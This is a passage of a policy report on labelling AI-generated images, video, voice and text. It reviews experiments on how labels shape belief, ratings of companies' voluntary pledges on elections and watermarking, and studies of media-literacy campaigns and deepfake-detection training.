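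On these figures, a low labelling rate could do harm. Suppose that a label makes people four points better at rejecting a fake and a missing label makes them four points worse. Labelling then helps on average only if more than half of fakes are labelled. At the 33% rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on sensitive subjects, people would do about one point worse than with no labels. At the 61% rate in their upload test, they would do about one point better. If a missing label makes people eight points worse, as in the third group, the platform would need to label more than two-thirds of fakes for labelling to help.

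Even if every AI image were labelled, conventional fakes would not be. AI images made up only 16% of the misleading image posts on X that Chrysidis and colleagues sorted. If perfect labelling improved people's judgements on that 16% by four points and worsened them on the other 84% by four, people would do nearly three points worse on misleading posts overall. The net effect would improve as AI's share grows.

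Both calculations rest on one experiment, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Participants had read that the platform used a system to label AI images, so they had reason to infer something from a missing label. Ordinary users may expect less, especially if they rarely see labels. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. Wittenberg and colleagues mentioned the risk but could not measure it because they showed each person only one post. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan address the effect in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues cite that study twice, once among studies in which labels help to inform people and counter misinformation, and once among studies that cast doubt on how well labels work.

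Platforms can reduce the risk that users take unlabelled posts as genuine by explaining what a missing label means. A notice such as "we found no AI mark in this file" does not imply that the file is genuine. At present, social media feeds normally show nothing beside an unlabelled post.

### Lost belief in true claims

The largest change in the table is for true claims with AI images, where correct labels cut the share of right answers from 45% to 37%. That loss is about twice the gain on false claims. Participants were already wary and rejected most true claims without labels, and the labels made them reject more.

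The researchers constructed these posts because they found too few real examples. They took AI images from misleading posts and rewrote the captions to make the claims true, as in a post about Lady Gaga's appearance in the second series of *Wednesday*. The pictures may therefore have looked more suspicious than an honest publisher's illustrations would. The text result does not have this weakness, because Wang and colleagues kept the article identical and changed only the notice.

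Labels probably do little harm to news publishers at present, because few newsrooms illustrate their stories with realistic AI images. The harm is more serious for a charity or health agency that uses generated pictures to explain correct advice and labels them as the law requires. It loses some credibility by being honest, while someone who posts the same picture without a label does not. The loss seems to be limited to the labelled item, since Wang and colleagues found that the label did not make readers more worried about misinformation in general.

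False labels on genuine recordings are a separate danger. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed a real actor giving John Carter's confession and told some viewers that this video was a deepfake. The share who thought him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A person caught on camera could create the same doubt by calling the recording a deepfake, a tactic that researchers call the "liar's dividend". A platform that relies on a classifier will sometimes create it by mistakenly labelling a genuine recording as fake.

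General warnings make people more doubtful without helping them identify fakes. When Clark and Lewandowsky only reminded viewers that deepfakes exist, the viewers were no more likely to identify the fake video, but they became less convinced by both the fake confession and the genuine one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

### Whether people notice

Labels were more prominent in the experiments than they are on most platforms. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning before the video, and Spearing and colleagues kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put black text on a white background in the top corner of the picture and told participants beforehand what it meant. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first, even though they saw only one post.

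Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tracked the eyes and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at AI-generated and real faces. A label did not change how quickly their eyes settled on the face. When there was a label, their eyes stopped more often and more briefly, but they did not look for longer overall, so the label divided their attention between it and the face. Brain responses differed between labelled and unlabelled faces, but not between AI-generated and real ones. The researchers conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

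People scrolling past a post don't see a label that appears only in its description, as many on Instagram do. If they have learned to expect labels on AI content, they may even take the post as genuine. The share of fakes with a visible label is therefore the figure that matters for viewers.

A screen that covers the picture until the viewer taps it would be hard to miss. Wittenberg and colleagues mention this option and its drawbacks. A screen would be excessive for a cartoon or a holiday picture with a new sky, so a platform would have to choose which posts to cover. To do that, it would have to make the judgement about harm that origin labels avoid.

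### What the laboratory leaves out

People in experiments pay attention because it is their task. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants to identify false claims, which few people set out to do when they open TikTok. Social media users typically spend only a few seconds on a post, so some effects would probably shrink because many viewers would not see the label or think about the claim. However, viewers in a hurry could rely more on labels as a shortcut.

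All the results on sharing are based on what participants said they would do. They had no followers to impress and risked nothing by passing on a fake. They also saw posts from strangers or invented accounts, whereas real posts often come from friends or from public figures whom viewers already like or distrust. Researchers could record actual shares in a live feed, but they would need the platform's cooperation to label other people's posts, or a realistic imitation of the platform.

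Small effects can still matter on a large platform. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views. If each view came from a different person and a label changed the minds of 2.8% of viewers, about 4,500 fewer people would believe a typical deepfake. Small side effects also add up, and they would affect many more posts because most posts carry no label.

Single sessions also don't show what happens after a person has seen many labels. People may stop noticing them, as they do with cookie notices, or learn that a label is a poor guide to truth. They may also lose trust in the labels. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67% thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled and 49% thought that some human-made images had been falsely labelled. Even so, three-quarters of those who saw labels in the study wanted them on real platforms.

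Many of the experiments also date from a time when AI images and text were less familiar. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and about half of the people Wang and colleagues asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI. In that British study, a few sentences of neutral explanation removed about two-thirds of the label's effect on perceived accuracy. As AI becomes more familiar, labels may reduce the credibility of true content less, but they may also give less protection against deceptive images.

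## What companies have pledged and delivered

AI companies and platforms began promising to mark and label generated media about three years before the EU or California required it. They made these promises mainly through commitments to the White House, through the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, and by joining C2PA, the industry group behind signed metadata.

| Arrangement | What companies promised | Who could check | Cost of falling short |
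|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from 2023 | Develop marks for AI images, video and audio, and tools to identify their own output | Nobody had the job; outsiders could read what companies published | No penalty |
| AI Elections Accord, 2024 | Eight steps against deceptive AI election content, from marking files to educating the public | Companies reported on themselves, without an audit | No penalty |
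| C2PA membership | Work on a shared standard for signed metadata | Anyone can test whether a file carries valid metadata | A dishonest signer can lose trusted status; an unsigned file costs nothing |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments on AI to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the fifth commitment, companies agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content made with their public tools, and to offer a way to check whether a file came from their own system.

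The promise did not cover text. It applied only to systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark and that were more powerful than the models already available in 2023, so a company could keep running an older image generator without any mark. The White House also set up no way to monitor what companies did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

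Marking had the best score of the eight commitments, at 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed by default. The other eight companies averaged 84%. Six of them got full marks, and all six were on C2PA's steering committee. Stability AI, which got 75%, and Apple, which got 0%, had no tie to it. The scores measure whether a company had a marking system, not how many of its files carried a mark.

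It is also unclear how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. None of the 16 companies scored any points on the item about helping citizens to understand AI, the closest thing in the document to public education.

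In 2024 the White House secured separate pledges on sexual images made or shared without consent. These were more precise and set different obligations for Meta and Microsoft because the two companies run different kinds of platform. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest White House pledge, which AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, concerns the safety of the most capable models.

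### The AI Elections Accord

Twenty companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. They included toolmakers such as OpenAI and Adobe and platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X. The companies set no timeline and did not say how each would carry out its promises (Reuters, *OpenAI, Meta and other tech giants sign effort to fight AI election*, 2024). The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

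A year later, when 27 companies had signed, the Brennan Center published an evaluation, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies had three chances to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to 26 of them in May 2024, and 22 replied. About half of the companies posted an update on the Accord's website, and 12 answered a request from the Brennan Center in December. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, which may explain why more companies replied to him.

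For each commitment, the researchers rated whether a company's report showed that it had met the promise, partly met it, or not met it, then kept the best of the three ratings. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that they did not check the companies' claims. A company could therefore earn full marks by describing its policies well, but would score badly if it did good work without describing it.

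The table below counts the final ratings for each commitment.

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop marking and other protective technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess AI models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detect deceptive content on platforms | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Respond to it, for example with labels | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
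| Share tools and methods with other companies | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tell the public what the company is doing | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Work with civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Educate the public | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

Companies reported most fully on detecting deceptive content. They failed most often on public education, where Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs and Stability AI, which all make generative tools, reported nothing that counted. Ten companies reported real public education programmes.

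Ratings differed widely between companies.

| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI (each) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, TikTok (each) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs, Microsoft (each) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Truepic | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Snap | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adobe, Anthropic (each) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| IBM | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
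| TrueMedia | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| McAfee | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Inflection, Stability AI (each) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Arm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GitHub | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| LG AI Research | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Intuit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Trend Micro | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nota | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| NetApp, Zefr (each) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Some of the low scores are misleading. Microsoft answered for its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, and the researchers credited each only with what Microsoft said about it by name. Warner's office never wrote to Zefr. Adobe got partial credit on detection partly because it told Warner that detection software was not yet accurate enough to rely on, a defensible view given classifiers' error rates.

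Other gaps are harder to excuse. Microsoft described its marks, grants and training sessions at length but never mentioned assessing its existing models for election risks. X reported nothing on marking files. It told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what software they used to detect it. LG AI Research answered all three requests but did not fully meet any commitment, because it mostly described general AI education and unfinished projects. Across the 196 applicable ratings, companies met 38% of their commitments, partly met 30%, and failed to meet or did not report on the other 32%.

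Google and Meta both got the top rating for detecting deceptive content and for responding to it, but both were still regularly failing to label the output of their own AI tools when Indicator tested them eight months later. Technically, this broke no promise under the Accord, because the companies had signed up only for the 2024 elections.

The public-education ratings also depend on who does the scoring. Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met that commitment in the Brennan Center ratings, but all five scored zero on the White House item about helping citizens understand AI. The first promise is about election fakes and the second is about AI in general. Even so, a company can truthfully cite one evaluation as a success and leave out the other.

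### What C2PA membership involves

Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all held seats on C2PA's steering committee. Companies often cite membership as evidence that they are acting. Stability AI, for example, pointed to its membership in the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related group that promotes the C2PA standard, but the Brennan Center gave it only partial credit because the company described no specific contribution.

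Companies can join C2PA long before they change their practices. Meta joined its steering committee in September 2024, but in March 2026 Instagram still appeared unable to read C2PA metadata from other members.

Unlike the other pledges, the standard lets outsiders check for themselves whether a company signs its files. The industry can also stop trusting the signature of a company that signs false statements, but it has no such power over a company that doesn't sign its files at all.

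### The 2026 midterm elections

Warner tried again before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In March he wrote to 17 companies, eight of which, including Midjourney, Canva, Pinterest and Reddit, had not signed the Accord (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). He asked toolmakers to put both metadata and prominent visible watermarks on everything their products made, and to require the same of any business that resold or repackaged them. The second request addressed a weakness, since many apps that run on other companies' models add no marks. He asked platforms to check uploads for marks, run classifiers on unmarked files, and keep a public database of generated or manipulated media that broke their rules.

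In 2024 the companies' replies to Warner became public, and the Brennan Center used them in its ratings. No reply to the March 2026 letter appears to be public. In June, campaigners used Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) to ask companies to extend the Accord to future elections, label AI content and publish regular reports. By October Warner had sent 25 companies what he called a "fairly testy letter", and he told reporters that they had "hugely failed" to remove or label election fakes, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*. Warner was running for re-election at the time. Other senior Democrats made similar complaints and called for stronger safeguards, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*.

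Tests by the Brennan Center give firmer evidence than the senator's remarks. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that six chatbots all refused to endorse false election claims. But when the team asked AI tools for fake election images, video and audio, every tool produced convincing fakes, including a memo on government letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI images, including their own. This last result is weaker evidence about marking than it seems, because asking a chatbot about a picture is different from checking it with the company's watermark decoder.

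When the team repeated some of the tests in October, Google's Gemini no longer added the visible watermark it had used in the spring, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now answered such requests with cartoons. Another safeguard was easy to undo. When Runway drew someone tampering with post, it replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, but Gemini put the ballots back when the team asked. The companies made these changes on their own authority, and their pledges gave users no way to object when a safeguard disappeared.

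Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the leading AI labs set up war rooms for the election. Staff there can respond to fakes they notice, but they leave no record that would let outsiders judge how many they missed.

### The case for voluntary standards

Lisinska and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, make the fullest case for a voluntary approach in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*. They argue that a duty to label all AI content is impractical because the content is so varied, marks are easy to defeat and rules differ between countries. They also think it targets the wrong problem, since labels do little about disinformation, copyright violations or harmful deepfakes. They propose voluntary C2PA labels for all content, human-made or AI-generated, along with literacy campaigns and separate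 measures against each kind of harm.

Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said that pledges were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see a rule in action before writing it into law. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Reuters that a joint pledge would avoid a "hodgepodge" of separate company schemes. In PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center said that companies also have their own reasons to act, but that the accord's language was weaker than one might have expected.

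Defenders of the pledges can also cite the 2024 elections, but the elections are weak evidence because nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without the pledges. AI fakes did not cause the disruption many had feared, and Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives AI labs and public policies some of the credit. The Brennan Center agrees that there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the outcome of a major election.

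The record supports parts of this case. Large companies did pledge early, and they mark their output far more often than obscure apps do. Lisinska and Castro are also right that AI labels would miss most misleading posts, which use genuine pictures with false captions. Credentials on genuine photographs might help with those posts, and might make viewers less likely to take a missing AI label as a sign that a picture is authentic.

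But their objection that marks are easy to defeat applies just as much to the C2PA metadata they recommend, which a screenshot removes. A voluntary scheme for all content would also need the makers of most cameras, phones and editing programs to take part, and so far only a few cameras and phones sign their pictures. Even companies that share a standard produced Clegg's hodgepodge, because they used different versions of it. The clearest example of what a legal duty can add is text, which the White House commitments did not cover and OpenAI began marking only when the AI Act required it to.

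Most critics of the pledges want them both tightened and backed by law. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises, fitted to each company's role, with public evidence that the company has kept them. The Brennan Center suggests that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits. The EU's code of practice goes further, because a legal duty backs it.

### Governments that rely on guidance

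Some governments have asked companies to act without requiring it. Canada has a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, and the US standards agency NIST publishes an optional framework for managing AI risks. The G7 group of large economies has a code of conduct with 11 commitments, including one on technical standards. Australia has also preferred guidance on labelling over legal duties.

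The United Kingdom had no law specifically requiring AI labels when the House of Commons Library reviewed the subject in January 2026. Toolmakers could choose whether to add watermarks or credentials, and many made them optional for users. Pellicano, a trainee solicitor at Reed Smith, concluded that platform rules, advertising standards, consumer protection law and fear of bad publicity often set the standard in practice. In March the government moved towards considering compulsory labels.

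Article 50 applies to British companies that serve customers in the EU, even though Britain has no equivalent law. Pellicano expected the EU's code, then still a draft, to become the practical standard for UK companies too. A toolmaker that builds a marking system for its European customers has little reason to switch it off for British ones, so Britain may get much of the marking without passing a law. It would get visible labels less easily, because they depend on the people who post, and a British company that publishes only for a British audience has no duty to add them.

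## Whether education campaigns work

Fewer signatories of the AI Elections Accord reported keeping their promise on public education than any other promise, but a few large companies do run campaigns. These companies usually publish how many people a campaign reached, but not whether those people learned anything. Independent experiments provide some of the missing evidence. Short training helps people recognise generated images, but most of the gain from the best method disappeared within two weeks, and some kinds of training also make people doubt genuine pictures.

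### Three campaigns

TikTok set up a $2 million fund for AI education in November 2025, according to its *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). By July 2026 it had committed more than $4 million, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026). The money supports outside organisations, such as the youth programme NoFiltr and the computing-education charity the Raspberry Pi Foundation, that make videos for the platform.

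In July TikTok added a guide that it made with the National Association for Media Literacy Education, a US organisation, and Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok launches AI literacy measures*, describes videos and explainers that teach users to identify AI-generated content. TikTok also says in its announcement that the guide will help people "use AI tools responsibly". TikTok offers such tools, so the guide is partly an introduction to its own products.

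TikTok also announced an in-app learning hub that shows detection tips when a user searches for an AI-related term, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Interspace Music's *TikTok Launches AI Literacy Hub, Joins C2PA at AI for Good Summit* lists South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya among the first markets. More people will probably see tips in search results than on a help page. But the hub reaches people who are already thinking about AI, and someone taken in by a fake flood video has no reason to search for such terms.

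The partners' videos had more than 200 million views by July, or about one view for every two cents committed. TikTok has not said how many different people watched, how many watched to the end or whether any got better at spotting fakes. Tubefilter (2026) doubted that the new measures would be visible enough to matter. It pointed to YouTube's media-literacy hub, Hit Pause, as one of the world's most-watched channels, which is also a measure of reach.

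Microsoft's campaign was a free online quiz called "Real or Not", in which people see 15 images at a time and judge which are deepfakes. GeekWire noted that the accompanying tips page, published before the 2024 US election, named no reliable visual giveaway and told people to check their sources. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 quiz answers from more than 12,500 people and found that 62% were correct.

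Before taking the quiz, 46% of respondents called AI images hard to spot, and afterwards 91% did, according to ConnectSafely's *AI or Not?*. ConnectSafely also reports that people identified only 38% of the images correctly. Roca and colleagues' players got exactly 38% wrong, so someone may have inverted the figure, or it may come from a different group. Neither source reports whether players identified images more accurately afterwards.

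The best-tested industry campaign is Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", an older campaign unrelated to AI that told users to look closely at headlines, web addresses and sources. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, summarise an independent trial by Guess and colleagues, in which the tips improved Americans' ability to tell false headlines from real ones by 26.5%. Kamali and colleagues say the effect did not persist, but in the original 2020 paper the American gain was still measurable several weeks later. A gain among educated Indians had disappeared by then, and the tips had no effect in a mostly rural part of India.

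### How often untrained people are right

If half the items in a test are generated, guessing gives an average score of 50%, so scores between 50% and 60% show very little skill. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, gave 165 people deliberately difficult images, and they averaged 54%. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them from tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, and they averaged 62.5%.

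Averages don't show whether people miss fakes or wrongly reject genuine items, but four other studies report the two errors separately. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of one person speaking. The fakes came from video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 people on silent clips of historical footage, film scenes and nature. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice generators. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) covers still images of everyday life and more sensitive subjects.

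| Material | Generated items recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of a person speaking | 53% | 76% |
| Clips of history, film and nature | 57% | 64% |
| Voices | 71% | 64% |
| Images of everyday life | 58% | 80% |
| Images of sensitive subjects | 40% | 79% |

People were worst at recognising generated images of sensitive subjects, where a mistake is likely to matter most. Detection also varied greatly by tool. Viewers in the DF26 study caught 77% of the clips from Grok Imagine but only 25% of those that an open model, LTX 2.3, had animated from a genuine first frame. They also wrongly called 24% of genuine clips fake, so they were effectively unable to tell the LTX 2.3 clips from genuine ones.

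Some tests are much easier. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people recognised about 85% of AI portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3, and about the same share of genuine ones. Participants in their twenties scored 88.5% overall, compared with 71.8% for those in their fifties. An average for the whole public would therefore overstate how well many older people can protect themselves.

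Education matters most for voices, because a phone call has no label. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored below chance on average. They relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, which current voice generators can imitate. A campaign against voice fraud would do better to teach people a routine, such as hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number, because it works however convincing the voice is. None of these experiments tested such advice.

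People also misjudge how their skill compares with others'. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores almost exactly on average, but placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high among their peers. Those who were too certain about individual videos were more willing to share them and more likely to call them human-made. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were also more overconfident. The study shows only correlations, but it suggests that campaigns could leave people feeling expert without making them more accurate.

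### What training adds

The most informative trial is *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none, then asked them to judge 15 images, 10 of which were AI-generated. The tips covered wrong hands, an over-polished look, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and unlikely scenes. Two weeks later, 764 participants judged a new set.

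| Lesson | Deepfakes recognised straight away | Deepfakes recognised two weeks later | Genuine photos recognised straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| Written tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 61.5% | 81.4% |
| Practice with right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
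| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 64.0% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of plain tips produced a statistically significant gain, and adding example pictures nearly doubled it, to 13 percentage points. After two weeks, the group that had seen the pictures was still 4.9 points ahead of the untrained group, but this difference, 38% of the original gain, was no longer statistically significant. A third of the participants had dropped out, so the follow-up was too small to establish whether the gain had disappeared or only shrunk.

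The results for genuine photographs are less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which describes the lessons as maintaining trust in real images. People who saw the tips with pictures recognised genuine photos at a rate 4 percentage points lower than the untrained group. The difference could be chance, but the trial could not rule out a loss of up to 9 points. If the 4-point drop is real, the lesson improves overall accuracy only when more than about a quarter of the images people see are generated. With fewer fakes, the extra mistakes about genuine photos would outnumber the extra fakes caught.

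Other trials on faces found the same trade-off. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which training raised accuracy on AI portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which tested 184 people, the trained half scored only 2.79 points higher than the rest and became worse at recognising real faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills caught only about 30% of AI faces, and that five minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

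Kamali and colleagues' own experiment is the main exception. In 2024, an expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute training session using 50 AI images and seven real ones. The analysts judged one set of images before the session and another after it, and half saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. About three-quarters of the gain came from genuine photos, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. Accuracy on AI images rose by only 4 points, which could have been chance.

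The session included real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as poor focus and compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove AI was involved. This may explain the unusual result. But the trial was small, nobody retested the analysts later, and a live half-hour session with an expert is very different from a short video on a phone.

Training people to recognise AI voices has achieved little. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 listeners about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of voice began to differ, but their answers barely improved. In Müller and Choong's game, which gave the correct answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. Some of that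 difference may be because better players kept going.

### Whether lessons carry over to newer tools

None of these trials trained people on one generation of tools and tested them on the next, so the evidence is indirect. Shykula and colleagues mixed clips from two older deepfake collections with their new ones. The same viewers caught 75% and 70% of the fakes from the older collections but 53% of the new ones, although they were about equally good at recognising genuine clips from all three sources. Experience with older fakes evidently had not prepared them for newer ones.

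Tips about visible flaws go out of date as tools improve, and Geissler and colleagues' example pictures came mostly from DALL-E 3, an image model from 2023. Teaching people to look more closely can't help when they do no better than guessing, as with the LTX 2.3 clips. Fresh examples help in the short term: *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* reports that seeing a few raised recognition of AI images from 42% to 56%. A campaign would therefore need new material for each generation of tools and would have to reach the same people again.

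General advice does not depend on the flaws of one tool. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. Brief explanations given in advance, such as how AI systems produce content and why they make errors, reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, an effect at least comparable to that of labels on misleading images. However, most trials took place under controlled conditions in the United States and Western Europe.

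Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and others, who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. Telling people to look for other sources or "check before you share" may therefore backfire unless a campaign also teaches them which results to trust.

### Doubting genuine media

In 2026, Müller and Choong repeated a listening game first run in 2021. Players' accuracy on fake voices hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on genuine voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The 2026 players mistook more than a third of genuine recordings for fakes. The players chose to take part, and the two games used different recordings, so growing suspicion may not explain the whole fall. The comparison is still the best measurement of change over time.

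Other evidence on general scepticism is mixed. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 70% of people who had seen everyday images and 89% of those who had seen sensitive ones said they choose "AI" when they cannot decide. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but their figures don't support this. Viewers answered "AI" for slightly under half the clips, and half the clips were AI. The bias did appear for nature footage, where viewers recognised only 48% of genuine clips.

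Researchers disagree about whether such doubt is good. Valenzuela and Herasimenka welcome it as a result of public awareness, and note that people now find deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago. Müller and Choong see it as the main danger, because recordings lose their value as evidence in journalism and in court if listeners doubt them all. In their data, listeners became more doubtful of genuine voices but were no better protected against fakes.

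This doubt helps people who dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term and argued that such denials become more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. The claim was easy to refute because many other people had photographed and filmed the same crowd, but a single recording of a private conversation has no such corroboration.

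The most direct test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). In its survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real political scandals, and some also read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. These false denials won back some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but had little or no effect when people saw it on video. The experiments were run before convincing video generators were widely available, so video may offer less protection against such denials now. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment suggests that it does, because a false warning made viewers discount a real confession, although the warning came from the researchers and not from the person accused.

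A campaign that only teaches people to suspect what they see could make such denials more effective. Müller and Choong recommend that campaigns address excessive doubt as well as detection. Campaigns could do this by including genuine pictures that look odd, as in the analysts' training.

### The tobacco companies' precedent

Other industries have run public education campaigns about their own products, and researchers have studied the tobacco companies' campaigns closely. In 1998 Philip Morris began a US television campaign for teenagers with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke", and later ran advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking.

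Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth*, compared the amount of this advertising shown in different areas with survey answers from more than 100,000 American school students. Advertisements aimed at teenagers were not associated with less smoking. Among older students, each additional viewing of an advertisement aimed at parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. The study adjusted for other differences between areas but was not a randomised trial.

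Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006), in *Industry Sponsored Anti-smoking Ads and Adolescent Reactance*, tested tobacco companies' anti-smoking advertisements on 832 teenagers. The advertisements did not change the teenagers' intention to smoke, but they improved the teenagers' opinion of tobacco companies. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), who studied the industry's internal documents, concluded that its youth programmes were meant to prevent stricter laws.

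Education campaigns can reduce youth smoking. The "truth" campaign, which attacked the tobacco industry's conduct, was paid for with money from the companies' legal settlement with US states. It differed from the industry's own campaigns mainly in that the companies did not control the message. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) attributed about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to it.

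AI campaigns resemble the tobacco companies' campaigns in some respects. TikTok earns money from viewing time, including time spent on generated videos, and its campaign is aimed at changing users' behavior, not its feed. Like the tobacco companies, it can cite its spending when lawmakers ask what it has done. An independent campaign might cover how the platform recommends and pays for such videos.

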